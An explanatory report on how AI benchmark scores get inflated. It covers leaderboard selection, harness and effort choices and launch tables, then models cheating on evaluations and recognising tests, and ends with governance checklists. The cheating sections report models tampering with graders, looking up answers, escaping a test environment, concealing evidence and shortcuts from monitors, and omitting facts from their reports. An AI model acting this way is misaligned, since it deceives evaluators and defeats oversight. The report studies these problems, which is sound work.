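LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejected most of the criticism. It correctly objected that the simulation's spread between versions was arbitrary. It estimated the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and noted that this gain shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. The estimate is believable, since the simple formula gives about 14 points for the same case. If old and new votes count equally, another 3,000 votes would halve the gain.

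They also pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. That is true, but the complaint was that a company could choose the luckier of two equally good copies. Their objection to ArenaHard is stronger. ArenaHard uses a language model to judge answers to 500 fixed prompts, so a gain there doesn't prove a gain among human voters. Singh and colleagues had defended ArenaHard by noting its 98.6% correlation with Arena rankings, but a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained specially on Arena data.

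The two sides also disagree about fairness. LMArena replied that it had published its rules on pre-release testing in March 2024, that any company could submit as many versions as the system had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. Large companies had more models to submit. These points make favouritism harder to establish, but smaller labs still competed against rivals that had many more attempts.

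The least convincing part of the reply is the claim that any sizeable gain must come from "substantial model improvements". That is true only if improvement means getting more votes. Maverick's experimental version got more votes, but Meta evidently did not consider it the better model to release.

Arena has since tightened some of its rules. Its policy in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, still lets companies test several unreleased versions under anonymous labels. They receive the results privately and can withdraw a version before its rating stabilizes. If a company releases a tested model, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Companies that want a leaderboard place shortly before general release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ.

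The rule on new votes deals with luck, and the written confirmation deals with Meta's trick. But Arena, which earns money from companies it ranks, did not adopt the two main proposals by Singh and colleagues, which were to publish every private score and to cap the number of versions per company at, say, three. Companies can therefore still use private rounds to find out what voters like. A preliminary score is also available on launch day, when most press coverage appears.

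### How large a lead has to be

Outsiders usually don't know how many versions a company tested, so Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how many hidden versions a company could have tested before its published lead stops being convincing. For example, a lead might remain convincing for up to 17 versions, so it would not count as evidence if the company had tested 27.

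How much a company gains by testing many versions and publishing the best depends on how similar the versions are. If two versions get the same questions right and wrong, choosing between them gains the company little. Yang and Chen find that 27 related versions can have the same effect as 5 to 19 independent ones. At the usual 5% significance level, a model needs a lead of 1.64 standard errors in a single comparison, but with 27 hidden versions it would need about 2.3 to 2.8.

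The similarity between versions of a model is hard to measure, even with full access to them. In one family of small models, the correlation between versions was 0.90 across all the questions of two benchmarks. But leaderboards often rank models by their average benchmark score, and for that average the correlation was only 0.46. The smaller benchmark, GSM8K, supplied less than a tenth of the questions but 91% of the random variation in the average, and the versions agreed much less on it. When Yang and Chen treated whole subjects instead of single questions as the random sample, the correlation went back up to 0.92. So a company can't show that its selection was harmless just by showing that its versions mostly gave the same answers.

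They then checked 394 claims that one model was better than the model ranked just below it on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. For 391 of them, the lead was too small to count as evidence even if the company had tested only one version. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. Of the three that passed, the third-placed model's lead would no longer be convincing if its makers had tested three or more versions, while a lead of 3.01 standard errors on a later edition of the leaderboard survived every correction applied.

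Models ranked next to each other on a crowded leaderboard are the hardest to tell apart, though the top model may still be clearly better than the hundredth. A company therefore needs very little luck to climb a few places, and a press release about moving from fourth to third is usually worthless as evidence.

### Choosing the conditions

A company with only one version of a model can still choose among many settings, and the harness can matter more than any other. ARC-AGI-3 is the ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the foundation tested it in two harnesses, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The foundation's standard harness is simple and identical for all models, and each model has to choose what to write down for later steps. The one from OpenAI saves the model's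 reasoning from one request to the next and shortens long conversations.

Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness at maximum reasoning effort, at a cost of $26,098. In OpenAI's harness, it scored 99.9% for $18,817, and 96.7% with reasoning switched off. OpenAI published the 99.9% next to a score of 7.8% for its older GPT-5.6 Sol, which had run in the standard harness. With both models in the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a large improvement.

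The higher number can be defended. OpenAI's harness uses documented features that any developer can call, so customers may well get something close to that result. The company says it changed two settings to better match real-world use and did no special tuning for this test. By that reasoning, rivals should also be tested with the best available harness. Nvidia built one that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. ARC Prize has since decided to publish results from both kinds of harness side by side.

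Developers can also choose which reasoning effort to report, a setting that controls how long a model works before answering. The scores in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, are "the maximum at any effort", which is best-of-N selection over settings. If five effort levels were equally good and each score had a standard error of 2 percentage points, taking the highest would add about 2.3 points through luck. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Fable 5.2 did worse on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0 at its maximum setting than at the one below, while the average cost per task rose to $44.70. At a lower setting called High, it was $6.72. A buyer who sees only the best score can't tell how much the model cost per task at the setting that produced it.

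Retries can change a score just as much. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. OpenAI labelled both figures clearly. If each attempt had independently had a 55.9% chance of success, four attempts would have solved 96% of tasks, so many of the tasks were beyond the model. Retries are also less useful to a user who can't check which attempt is right.

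### A launch table, line by line

Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models in the same week of September 2026. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) observes that the published coding scores alone would rank Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 first, ahead of GPT-6, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 far behind. Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.1 first in its own coding comparison. Marie blames the lack of detail about harnesses, prompts, tools and sampling, because two scores for the same benchmark may not be comparable without it.

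OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra has more detail than most, in footnotes, so one can work out which comparisons are fair. These are ten of its 40 lines:

| Line | GPT-6 Astra | Best rival shown | Like for like? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5) | No. Astra had OpenAI's own harness. |
| BenchCAD | 95.9% | 84.3% (Claude Fable 5.1) | No. The Claude scores come from a modified test. |
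| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3% | 53.5% (Claude Fable 5) | Doubtful. Astra had extra instructions on writing clean, mergeable code. |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% | 70.2% (Claude Opus 5) | Roughly. Both scores cover the same offline tasks, but different teams ran them. |
| HealthBench Professional | 63.4% | 60.9% (Claude Fable 5) | Roughly. OpenAI tested the Claude models itself, with its own GPT-5.4 as grader. |
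| GPQA Diamond | 96.0% | 95.3% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | No stated difference, but the gap is one or two questions out of 198. |
| Internal Design Tasks | 50.0% | 35.8% (Claude Fable 5) | Impossible to check. The tasks are OpenAI's own. |
| Internal hallucination benchmark (lower is better) | 4.2% | None | No rival to compare. |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 61.2 | 65.7 (Claude Fable 5.1) | Yes. One outside firm tested all the models. |
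| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | 67.0 | 68.1 (Claude Opus 5) | Mostly. One outside firm did the testing, but Fable 5.1 is missing. |

Astra trails on both lines that an outside firm ran. The table also omits Fable 5.1's score on the coding index. TNW gives that score as 70, which would have put Astra further behind. Fable 5.1 was only days old, so OpenAI may not have had the number in time. Of the table's 40 lines, 17 include Fable 5.1 and 13 include no model from another company.

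To its credit, OpenAI published several results on which it lost, and its footnotes disclose most of the differences in the table above. It also defended the extra FrontierCode instructions as similar to those in Codex, its coding product, and not optimised for the test. But someone who reads only the bold claims at the top of the announcement will see the 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3 but not the 62.7%.

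OpenAI also changed some scores after publishing them. Fortune compared archived copies of the announcement and found five altered figures, according to TNW. Astra's rate on the hallucination benchmark went from 4.2% to 2% and back within a short time. Fable 5.1's score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. The percentages reported for this tier fit a set of 41 problems, so the three scores would correspond to 36, 32 and 34 problems solved. Differences of that size could plausibly be noise, and OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points with the version, harness and run. This variation explains why OpenAI had several scores to choose from, but not why it chose a particular one.

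Anka Reuel and her Stanford colleague Mike Hardy call it "benchmaxxing" when a company re-runs evaluations under different conditions until the score improves. They looked in OpenAI's technical documentation for the method behind its hallucination score and could not find even the number of test items. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI was less critical, saying that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch because everything from the model to the grading is still changing. He suggests that companies state what changed whenever they revise a published figure. This would take little effort and would help readers tell a corrected error from a higher score obtained by re-running the test.

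Anthropic's comparison table from November 2026 has similar problems. By Franzen's count, one of its two new models leads on 13 of 15 lines. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and Mythos is available only to approved organisations. Ordinary customers get Fable, so the lines Mythos wins, such as those on cybersecurity, describe a product most readers can't buy. On FrontierCode 2.0, Fable scored 49.1% at its second-highest effort setting, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1% at medium effort. Several lines have no Carbon score, and Anthropic acknowledged that the companies had used different tasks on one cybersecurity benchmark.

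A week later, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with a score of 78.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of computer use, against 72.8% for Fable 5.2. *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, reports that OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that it had left out nine tasks on which Fable handed over to a fallback model. Leaving them out is defensible because another model did that work, but people who pay for Fable get the fallback too. OpenAI's text compared Astra with Fable, which it beat by 5.5 points, but left out Gemini 4 Carbon, which appeared in the chart at 77.4%, only 0.9 points behind Astra.

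Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) compares the same models at their top effort settings. GPT-6.2 Astra came second overall, behind Fable 5.2 and ahead of Carbon, and led on some tests of science, 3D design and robotics. 极客公园 reports that it scored 53 in Artificial Analysis' separate ranking of coding agents, against 58 for Fable 5.2 and 55 for Carbon. OpenAI's model was strong on all these measures, but a company choosing a coding assistant would have learned more from the coding score of 53 than from the 78.3%.

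## AI models that cheat on the test or recognise it

Companies can raise a model's score by training it on test questions or publishing only its best result. A model can also raise its own score during the test, even if nobody at the company wants it to. It may look up the answer, tamper with the program that marks its work, or find some other way to pass without doing the task. Researchers call this cheating or reward hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that the word "cheating" need not imply that the model means to deceive anyone.

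### Why training can teach a model to cheat

Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in the high-scoring attempts more likely. But the grader checks only a stand-in for what the developer wants. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the example of unit tests, which stand in for working code. An agent that passes by tampering with the tests gets the same reward as one that writes good code, so training reinforces the tampering too.

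An invented example shows how fast this can happen. Suppose the developer keeps only the attempts that pass and trains the model to imitate them. Each round then multiplies the odds of cheating by the ratio of the pass rates:

$$\text{odds of cheating after a round} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{cheating})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{honest attempt})}$$

Suppose the model cheats in 2% of its attempts at a hard task, and that cheating works 90% of the time while honest attempts work 10% of the time. After one round of training, the model cheats in 16% of its attempts, after two rounds in 62%, and after three in 94%. On an easy task, where honest attempts also work 90% of the time, the share stays at 2%. So the pressure to cheat is strongest on tasks the model can't yet do, which fits Rogero's observation that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck. Real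 training is more complicated, and developers can penalise cheating that they notice, but training still rewards any cheating they miss.

Agents also have far more opportunity to cheat than chatbots, which can only guess on a multiple-choice test. An agent in a coding test can read files, run programs and often search the web, and the program that grades it may be on the same machine.

### Full marks without solving a task

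In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, built a program that attacked the grading of eight well-known agent benchmarks without attempting the tasks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the program scored at or near 100% on six of them. It scored about 98% on GAIA, which sets questions for a general assistant, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests the use of a desktop computer.

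In a May 2026 paper, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, the same team (Wang, Li and colleagues) sorts the flaws behind such results into eight classes. Several involve failing to separate the agent from the grader. If both work in the same environment, the agent can alter what the grader relies on. Some graders run code the agent supplies, or accept a test report the agent could have edited. Some benchmarks also give the agent permissions or internet access the task doesn't need.

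In other cases the answers come with the test, in a file or at a web address that the agent can reach. Some checks look only for a few expected words or for a property that is easy to produce without doing the task. When a language model does the grading, an answer can contain text that the model treats as an instruction to give a high mark. A flaw may be harmful only when combined with another. Internet access, for instance, matters only if there is something useful to find online.

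For the May paper, the team automated the search for flaws with a tool called BenchJack. It found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine. The team then used the tool to repeatedly attack and repair four benchmarks whose basic design was sound. The share of tasks it could exploit fell from nearly all to under 10%, and to zero on OSWorld and on WebArena, a test of web browsing. These benchmarks were evidently not hard to improve, but BenchJack was checking its own repairs, and a better attacker might still find exploitable flaws.

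The Berkeley team set out to cheat, so its scores show how weak the benchmarks were, not how often ordinary models exploit them. IQuest-Coder-V1 is one real case. Its makers reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but Wang and colleagues note that the model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' version histories. Without those answers, it would have scored about 61%.

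### One model, three time horizons

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, uses software tasks to estimate a model's time horizon. The time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. On one task, the model concealed code in its trial submissions to get information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

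METR could treat the runs with cheating in three ways, and the result depended almost entirely on the choice:

| Runs with cheating count as | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (METR leaves them out) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

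Counting the cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. Counting it as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, which nobody knows. Leaving those runs out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR did not consider any of the three resulting numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The outside evaluator was therefore relying partly on the developer's figures, and OpenAI also had the right to review its report.

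Other evidence suggests that 11.3 hours could be much too low. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), the security company Dreadnode tested 22 models on 23 hacking puzzles from the Cybench benchmark, in which the model has to find a hidden string of characters called the flag. Each model tried each puzzle under three sets of instructions. The first did not mention cheating, the second told the model not to search for the solution or read the flag directly, and the third listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. A language model reviewed every transcript, a program searched for anything it had missed, and a person settled the remaining disagreements.

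With no rule against cheating, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 each passed 19 puzzles, but GPT-5.5 solved 15 of its 19 without cheating, Opus 4.7 solved 11 and Opus 4.8 only 8. Cheating had hidden a large difference between the models, so it can distort rankings as well as scores. When the instructions ruled out cheating, Opus 4.8 solved 20 puzzles honestly, and 14 under the sterner wording, so it had cheated on many puzzles it was able to solve. Each model tried each puzzle only once per set of instructions, and Kouremetis and colleagues warn that totals can differ by about four through chance, but the rise from 8 to 20 is much larger than that. Marking Opus 4.8's cheating as failure when no rule forbade it would have understated its ability by more than half.

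### Why one audit finds 0.3% and another 37%

Across all 22 models, 78 of the 210 passes without a rule (37.1%) involved cheating, and every model but one cheated at least once. For an earlier audit of the same benchmark, Cybench, Hamin and Edelman searched past test logs at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST. They report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that a model succeeded by cheating in 0.3% of the Cybench logs. Kouremetis and colleagues report that another audit, Meerkat, found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%).

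AISI published its own figures in July 2026, from hacking tests with rules about what was allowed. It ran each of five models 475 times and used a language model to look for attempts to cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) lists the rates: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. If the runs were independent, the gap between the highest and lowest rates is about three standard errors, so it is probably real, but the order of the three OpenAI models could be due to chance.

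These audits count different things. Some count every attempt to cheat and others only cheating that worked, and some divide by all runs and others only by successful ones. Dreadnode's data allow all three calculations:

| Audit | Runs with an attempt to cheat | Runs passed with cheating | Passes that involved cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government, Cybench | Not given | 0.3% | Not given |
| Meerkat, Cybench | Not given | Not given | 3.4% |
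| UK government, own tests with rules | 7.8% to 14.1% | Not given | Not given |
| Dreadnode, no rule | 33.0% | 15.4% | 37.1% |
| Dreadnode, plain rule | 18.6% | 6.2% | 14.7% |
| Dreadnode, stern rule | 8.5% | 2.2% | 5.9% |

The fair comparison with the American 0.3% is therefore 15.4%, still about 50 times as high. Instructions explain much of the remaining gap, since a stern rule lowers Dreadnode's figure to 2.2%. Kouremetis and colleagues suspect that earlier evaluations had discouraged cheating by default. They also gave every model a ready-made search tool, tested newer models, and flagged a run if the model searched for the puzzle by name, whether or not it downloaded a solution. Hamin and Edelman describe 0.3% as a lower bound. When models are given rules and attempts are counted, the British and Dreadnode figures are not far apart.

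How often models cheat also depends on the type of task. Hamin and Edelman found successful cheating in 4.8% of logs on another hacking benchmark, where models crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended weakness. Kouremetis and colleagues recount that in 2025 METR found cheating in 0.7% of runs on its general tasks but over 30% on research engineering tasks. According to Buntz, the rate reached 100% on some of the engineering tasks where the model could see the scoring function. A cheating rate is meaningless without the task and the instructions.

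Whether all this counts as cheating is debatable. In Dreadnode's runs without a rule, nearly all of it was web search, and someone who gives an agent a search tool and asks for the flag hasn't forbidden it to search. The 37.1% figure is therefore poor evidence that the models are dishonest, but good evidence that their scores were inflated, because looking up a solution isn't hacking skill even when the rules allow it.

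Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, makes a similar point with chess. Hoang told OpenAI's Astra that the test measured "your ability" to beat a strong chess program, and left a chess engine within its reach. Astra used the engine in all 20 games. When Hoang added that "your own ability" meant what one can work out by one's own thinking, Astra used the engine in none of five games. Tools might reasonably count as part of an agent's ability, so the original instruction was ambiguous. Astra also never disclosed the engine in its final reports, which is harder to excuse.

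Clear rules do not always prevent cheating, though. In *LLMs are Capable of Misaligned Behavior Under Explicit Prohibition and Surveillance*, Ivanov (2025) gave models an impossible quiz and told them not to cheat and that they were being monitored, but some still cheated consistently. In seven runs under Dreadnode's stern rule, models referred to the rule and then broke it. Seven models also began looking for answers in the test's own files, which they had not done before, so the rule may have redirected some of the cheating.

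In AISI's worst case, the institute had misconfigured a test so that nobody could solve it. The model tried to get into the institute's systems by running code on an outside service, and set off a security alert. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

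### Catching it

Asking a model whether it cheated is the easiest check, but it is unreliable. When AISI asked, the models admitted their attempts inconsistently and described them as wrong less than half the time. Reading a model's written reasoning is also unreliable. Models often cheated without any reasoning about it, and some considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. AISI therefore combines an automated monitor with people who read transcripts. It believes no undetected cheating has affected its published capability results, but it can't be certain. The checking also takes time that an evaluator working to a launch date may not have.

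Companies seem to do less to detect cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues read the technical reports of all seven developers in their study. Four of the developers tested hacking ability, and none reported checking those results for cheating. Anthropic did check its software engineering results for Claude Opus 4.7 and excluded the trials with cheating, but it did not report doing so for hacking. It had earlier announced near-100% results on Cybench for Opus 4.6 and called the benchmark saturated. In Dreadnode's runs without a rule, that model passed 20 of 23 puzzles, 15 of them without cheating. Anthropic's set-up may have left less room for cheating, but readers could not tell from its report.

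Another approach is to plant a flaw in the test and record automatically whether the model exploits it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this for Terminal-Bench, so no person or language model has to judge whether the model cheated. However, a model may notice that the flaw was planted and leave it alone.

### When a model knows it is a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It can help a model cheat. BrowseComp tests whether models can find obscure information on the web, and Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. Awareness can also lead a model to behave better during a test than it otherwise would.

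This ability seems to be growing. *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (AIAIAI.FYI, December 2026) reported that, according to OpenAI, its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. Anthropic has tried to measure how much this matters, using tools that read a model's internal activity. A judge model scores each transcript of a simulated situation from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that the tested model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. In Anthropic's own report, 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The LessWrong user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gives little idea of how the choices changed. Readers can't tell whether Mythos 5.2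 would have behaved worse in real use, or by how much.

Google DeepMind's *AutoHoney* offers some evidence that models that recognise a test usually behave better, though there were notable exceptions. In experiments in four real codebases, researchers gave models a conflicting goal, such as promoting mechanical pencils, and an opportunity to pursue it secretly. Models can also misjudge what a test is for. Forkast reports that in one test by the evaluator Apollo Research, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to work out what the testers wanted and was completely wrong in about 70% of the samples.

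### Two readings of a low cheating rate

By December 2026, some models hardly cheated in tests. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an AI safety testing company, includes a benchmark of 25 scenarios that tempt an agent to cheat at ordinary work. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. According to InternetUA, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case counted as cheating, in which an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it.

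The seven lowest cheating rates all belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic models, which suggests that the two companies have trained their newest models to behave better. AISI found no link between capability and cheating, which suggests that the details of training matter a great deal and that a company that tries to remove cheating may well succeed. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, so the developers can't have trained on them directly.

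The other reading is that the newest models are better at recognising a test, and a small experiment with Fable 5.2 provides some evidence for this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) reports that the model took a shortcut in 34% of runs in an environment designed to tempt it. Adding one line that told the model the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced this to 7%. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, which took a shortcut in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it.

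The experiment took a couple of days, and its author calls the results very tentative. It used a single environment and the line that seemed most likely to have an effect. That line may also have hinted at what the testers wanted, as an explicit rule would. But peralice found that Fable 5.2 had misdescribed the numbers in some of its solutions so convincingly that the transcripts at first looked like grading errors. The model did cheat on an ordinary Terminal-Bench task whose flaws nobody had planted as bait.

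A little algebra shows why a low rate fits both readings. Suppose a model recognises the test in a share $r$ of runs. If it cheats at a rate of $c_{\text{seen}}$ in those runs and $c_{\text{unseen}}$ in the others, the measured rate is

$$m = r\,c_{\text{seen}} + (1 - r)\,c_{\text{unseen}}.$$

If a model never cheats when it recognises a test, a measured cheating rate of 0.8% could mean that it recognises no tests and cheats in 0.8% of runs, recognises 90% and cheats in 8% of the rest, or recognises 98% and cheats in 40% of the rest. Buyers want to know $c_{\text{unseen}}$, the cheating rate when the model doesn't recognise the test, but they can't work it out from Gray Swan's score alone. In peralice's test, if Fable 5.2 had recognised half of the unlabelled runs and behaved in them as it did in the labelled ones, it would have cheated in 61% of the rest, which is no better than Fable 5.1.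 Nobody knows whether it recognised half of the unlabelled runs or almost none.

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it found the model's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse behaviour. METR wrote that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. There were already some grounds for this worry, as OpenAI had reported incidents in which Sol tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

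Testers can check whether a low cheating rate means that a model behaves better or that it recognises tests and hides its cheating. Without that check, high and low rates would both count as evidence of cheating. If the model behaves better, its rate should stay low when testers remove the signs of a test, and should barely change when they announce one. It should also stay low on accidental flaws, like those in the Terminal-Bench task, and in ordinary use. If the model is only good at recognising tests, its rate should rise as the tests become more realistic. Developers are already building such tests, including Siren, a set of realistic simulations from Anthropic described in Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026).

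The most informative comparison is between tests and real work, where the developer can check whether agents cheat just as rarely. A developer can also look inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test, weaken those signs, and see whether its behaviour changes. Outsiders can rarely do either. METR considers it impossible to rule out successful evasion with a traditional pre-release test, because doing so requires deep access to the company's systems.

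A developer can also destroy the evidence by accident. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run that mistakenly penalised the model for taking shortcuts, based on its written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, which would have looked like success to anyone monitoring only the reasoning. But the model was not taking fewer shortcuts overall, and the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and METR credits OpenAI with the same restraint. An evaluator who relies on a model's written reasoning therefore needs to know whether the developer has ever trained against it, even by mistake.

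## How a governance checklist turns into box-ticking

Organisations can satisfy a governance checklist without preventing harm, much as a model trained with a flawed grader can learn to satisfy the grader without doing the task. Usually nobody plans this, and it can happen even when the people who wrote the checklist had a real harm in mind and the people who fill it in are honest. Each time someone rewords a requirement to make it easier to check, the requirement has a little less to do with that harm.

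### One item, from harm to tick

Take the item "bias testing has been carried out". Suppose a regulator introduced it for banks that use AI to screen loan applications, because lenders used to turn down young women on the assumption that they would soon stop working. The wording might have passed through these stages:

| Requirement | What can be true of a bank that meets it |
|---|---|
| The system does not refuse creditworthy applicants because of their sex or age. | Its customers are safe from this harm. |
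| The bank tests the system for bias before release. | The test found bias, and the bank released the system anyway. |
| The bank keeps a report on its bias testing. | The report describes a version that the bank has since replaced. |
| A manager confirms that "bias testing has been carried out". | The manager has never opened the report. |

Each change has a good reason. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so the original requirement is very hard to check, while anyone can check whether a test took place. A regulator with hundreds of banks to supervise can't attend the tests, so it asks for reports. Then it has too many reports to read, so it asks for a signature. A bank that tested carefully for months and a bank that ran one script in an afternoon now give the same answer, so a tick is almost no evidence of careful testing.

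The scope also shrinks to whatever is easy to show. The bank records its applicants' sex and age but not disability, so it compares refusals only by sex and then by age. Suppose it tests the system on 400 creditworthy applicants, 100 in each of four groups, and the system refuses 10 of the younger men, 30 of the younger women, 30 of the older men and 10 of the older women. The refusal rate is 20% for men and for women, and 20% for younger and for older applicants. Neither comparison reveals the disparity the regulator was worried about, even though the system refuses younger women three times as often as younger men.

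### Three theories of the gap

Sociologists studied this problem long before AI checklists existed. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many formal procedures because outsiders expect them, whether or not the procedures help with the work. A company that sets up a research department looks modern and responsible even if the department discovers nothing. Close inspection threatens such organisations because it would mostly produce a public record of inefficiency. They protect themselves by decoupling, or leaving a gap between their formal procedures and what they do in practice. Inspections become ceremonial, figures on results become scarce, and everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith.

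Their theory predicts that organisations in the same industry will have very similar policies but quite different practices. The gap between policy and practice should be small where outsiders can easily judge the product. Meyer and Rowan point out that customers and governments can inspect a car but can't so easily discredit a high school graduate. Similarly, buyers of a coding assistant soon find out whether its code runs, but they can't so easily check a company's claim to manage risk responsibly. Even where policy and practice differ, staff often make things run well behind the scenes, so a checklist that doesn't reflect practice doesn't prove that the system is bad.

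In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), the British accounting scholar Michael Power described how auditors who can't examine the work itself examine the organisation's systems for controlling it. Organisations respond by making themselves auditable, producing records that an auditor can check. Meyer and Rowan would expect the daily work to carry on much as before behind the paperwork. Power's theory allows for something worse, in which the paperwork changes the work. For example, an engineer might replace an open-ended search for problems with a standard test that leaves a tidy record.

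The American sociologist Lauren Edelman studied what happens when such procedures reach a court. Employers responded to vague civil rights laws with symbolic compliance, creating anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and compliance offices that often changed little. Unlike the other two theories, hers predicts that judges will come to accept the procedures as proof of compliance, so that organisations end up setting their own legal standard. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested this on a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly inferred from the mere presence of such procedures that an employer had not discriminated.

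In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) used the same opinions to find out who won. In one case, an employee sued over harassment by her supervisor, and her employer pointed to its complaint procedure. The procedure required her to complain first to the supervisor and did not protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged these flaws but said that "any reasonable policy will do" and ruled for the employer.

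Employers were much more likely to win when judges accepted a procedure without examining it. This may be partly because judges who had already decided for the employer cited the procedure afterwards as a reason. Krieger and colleagues report that, on average, out of every 82 procedures judges took into account, they accepted 40 without examining them, examined 22 and found them adequate, and examined 20 and found them inadequate. So judges rejected nearly half of the procedures they examined, though they may have examined mainly the suspicious ones.

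An investigator at an AI company could look for signs of each theory. If the policy is decoupled from practice, engineers' accounts of their work wouldn't match it. If Power is right, engineers may follow the policy faithfully and have less time to look for problems. If Edelman is right, the regulator would accept the policy as proof of compliance even after the system had harmed someone. *Working Law* (Edelman, 2016) names three conditions that encourage symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and intermediaries such as lawyers who interpret the law for companies. Rules that require "fair" AI or "appropriate" oversight tend to meet all three.

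### Surgical checklists

The best measurements of what a checklist achieves come from surgery, where researchers can count deaths. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, such as whether the patient has a known allergy and whether the team has counted the sponges. Staff confirm them aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, introduced the checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. The death rate fell from 1.5% among 3,733 patients beforehand to 0.8% among 3,955 afterwards, and the complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

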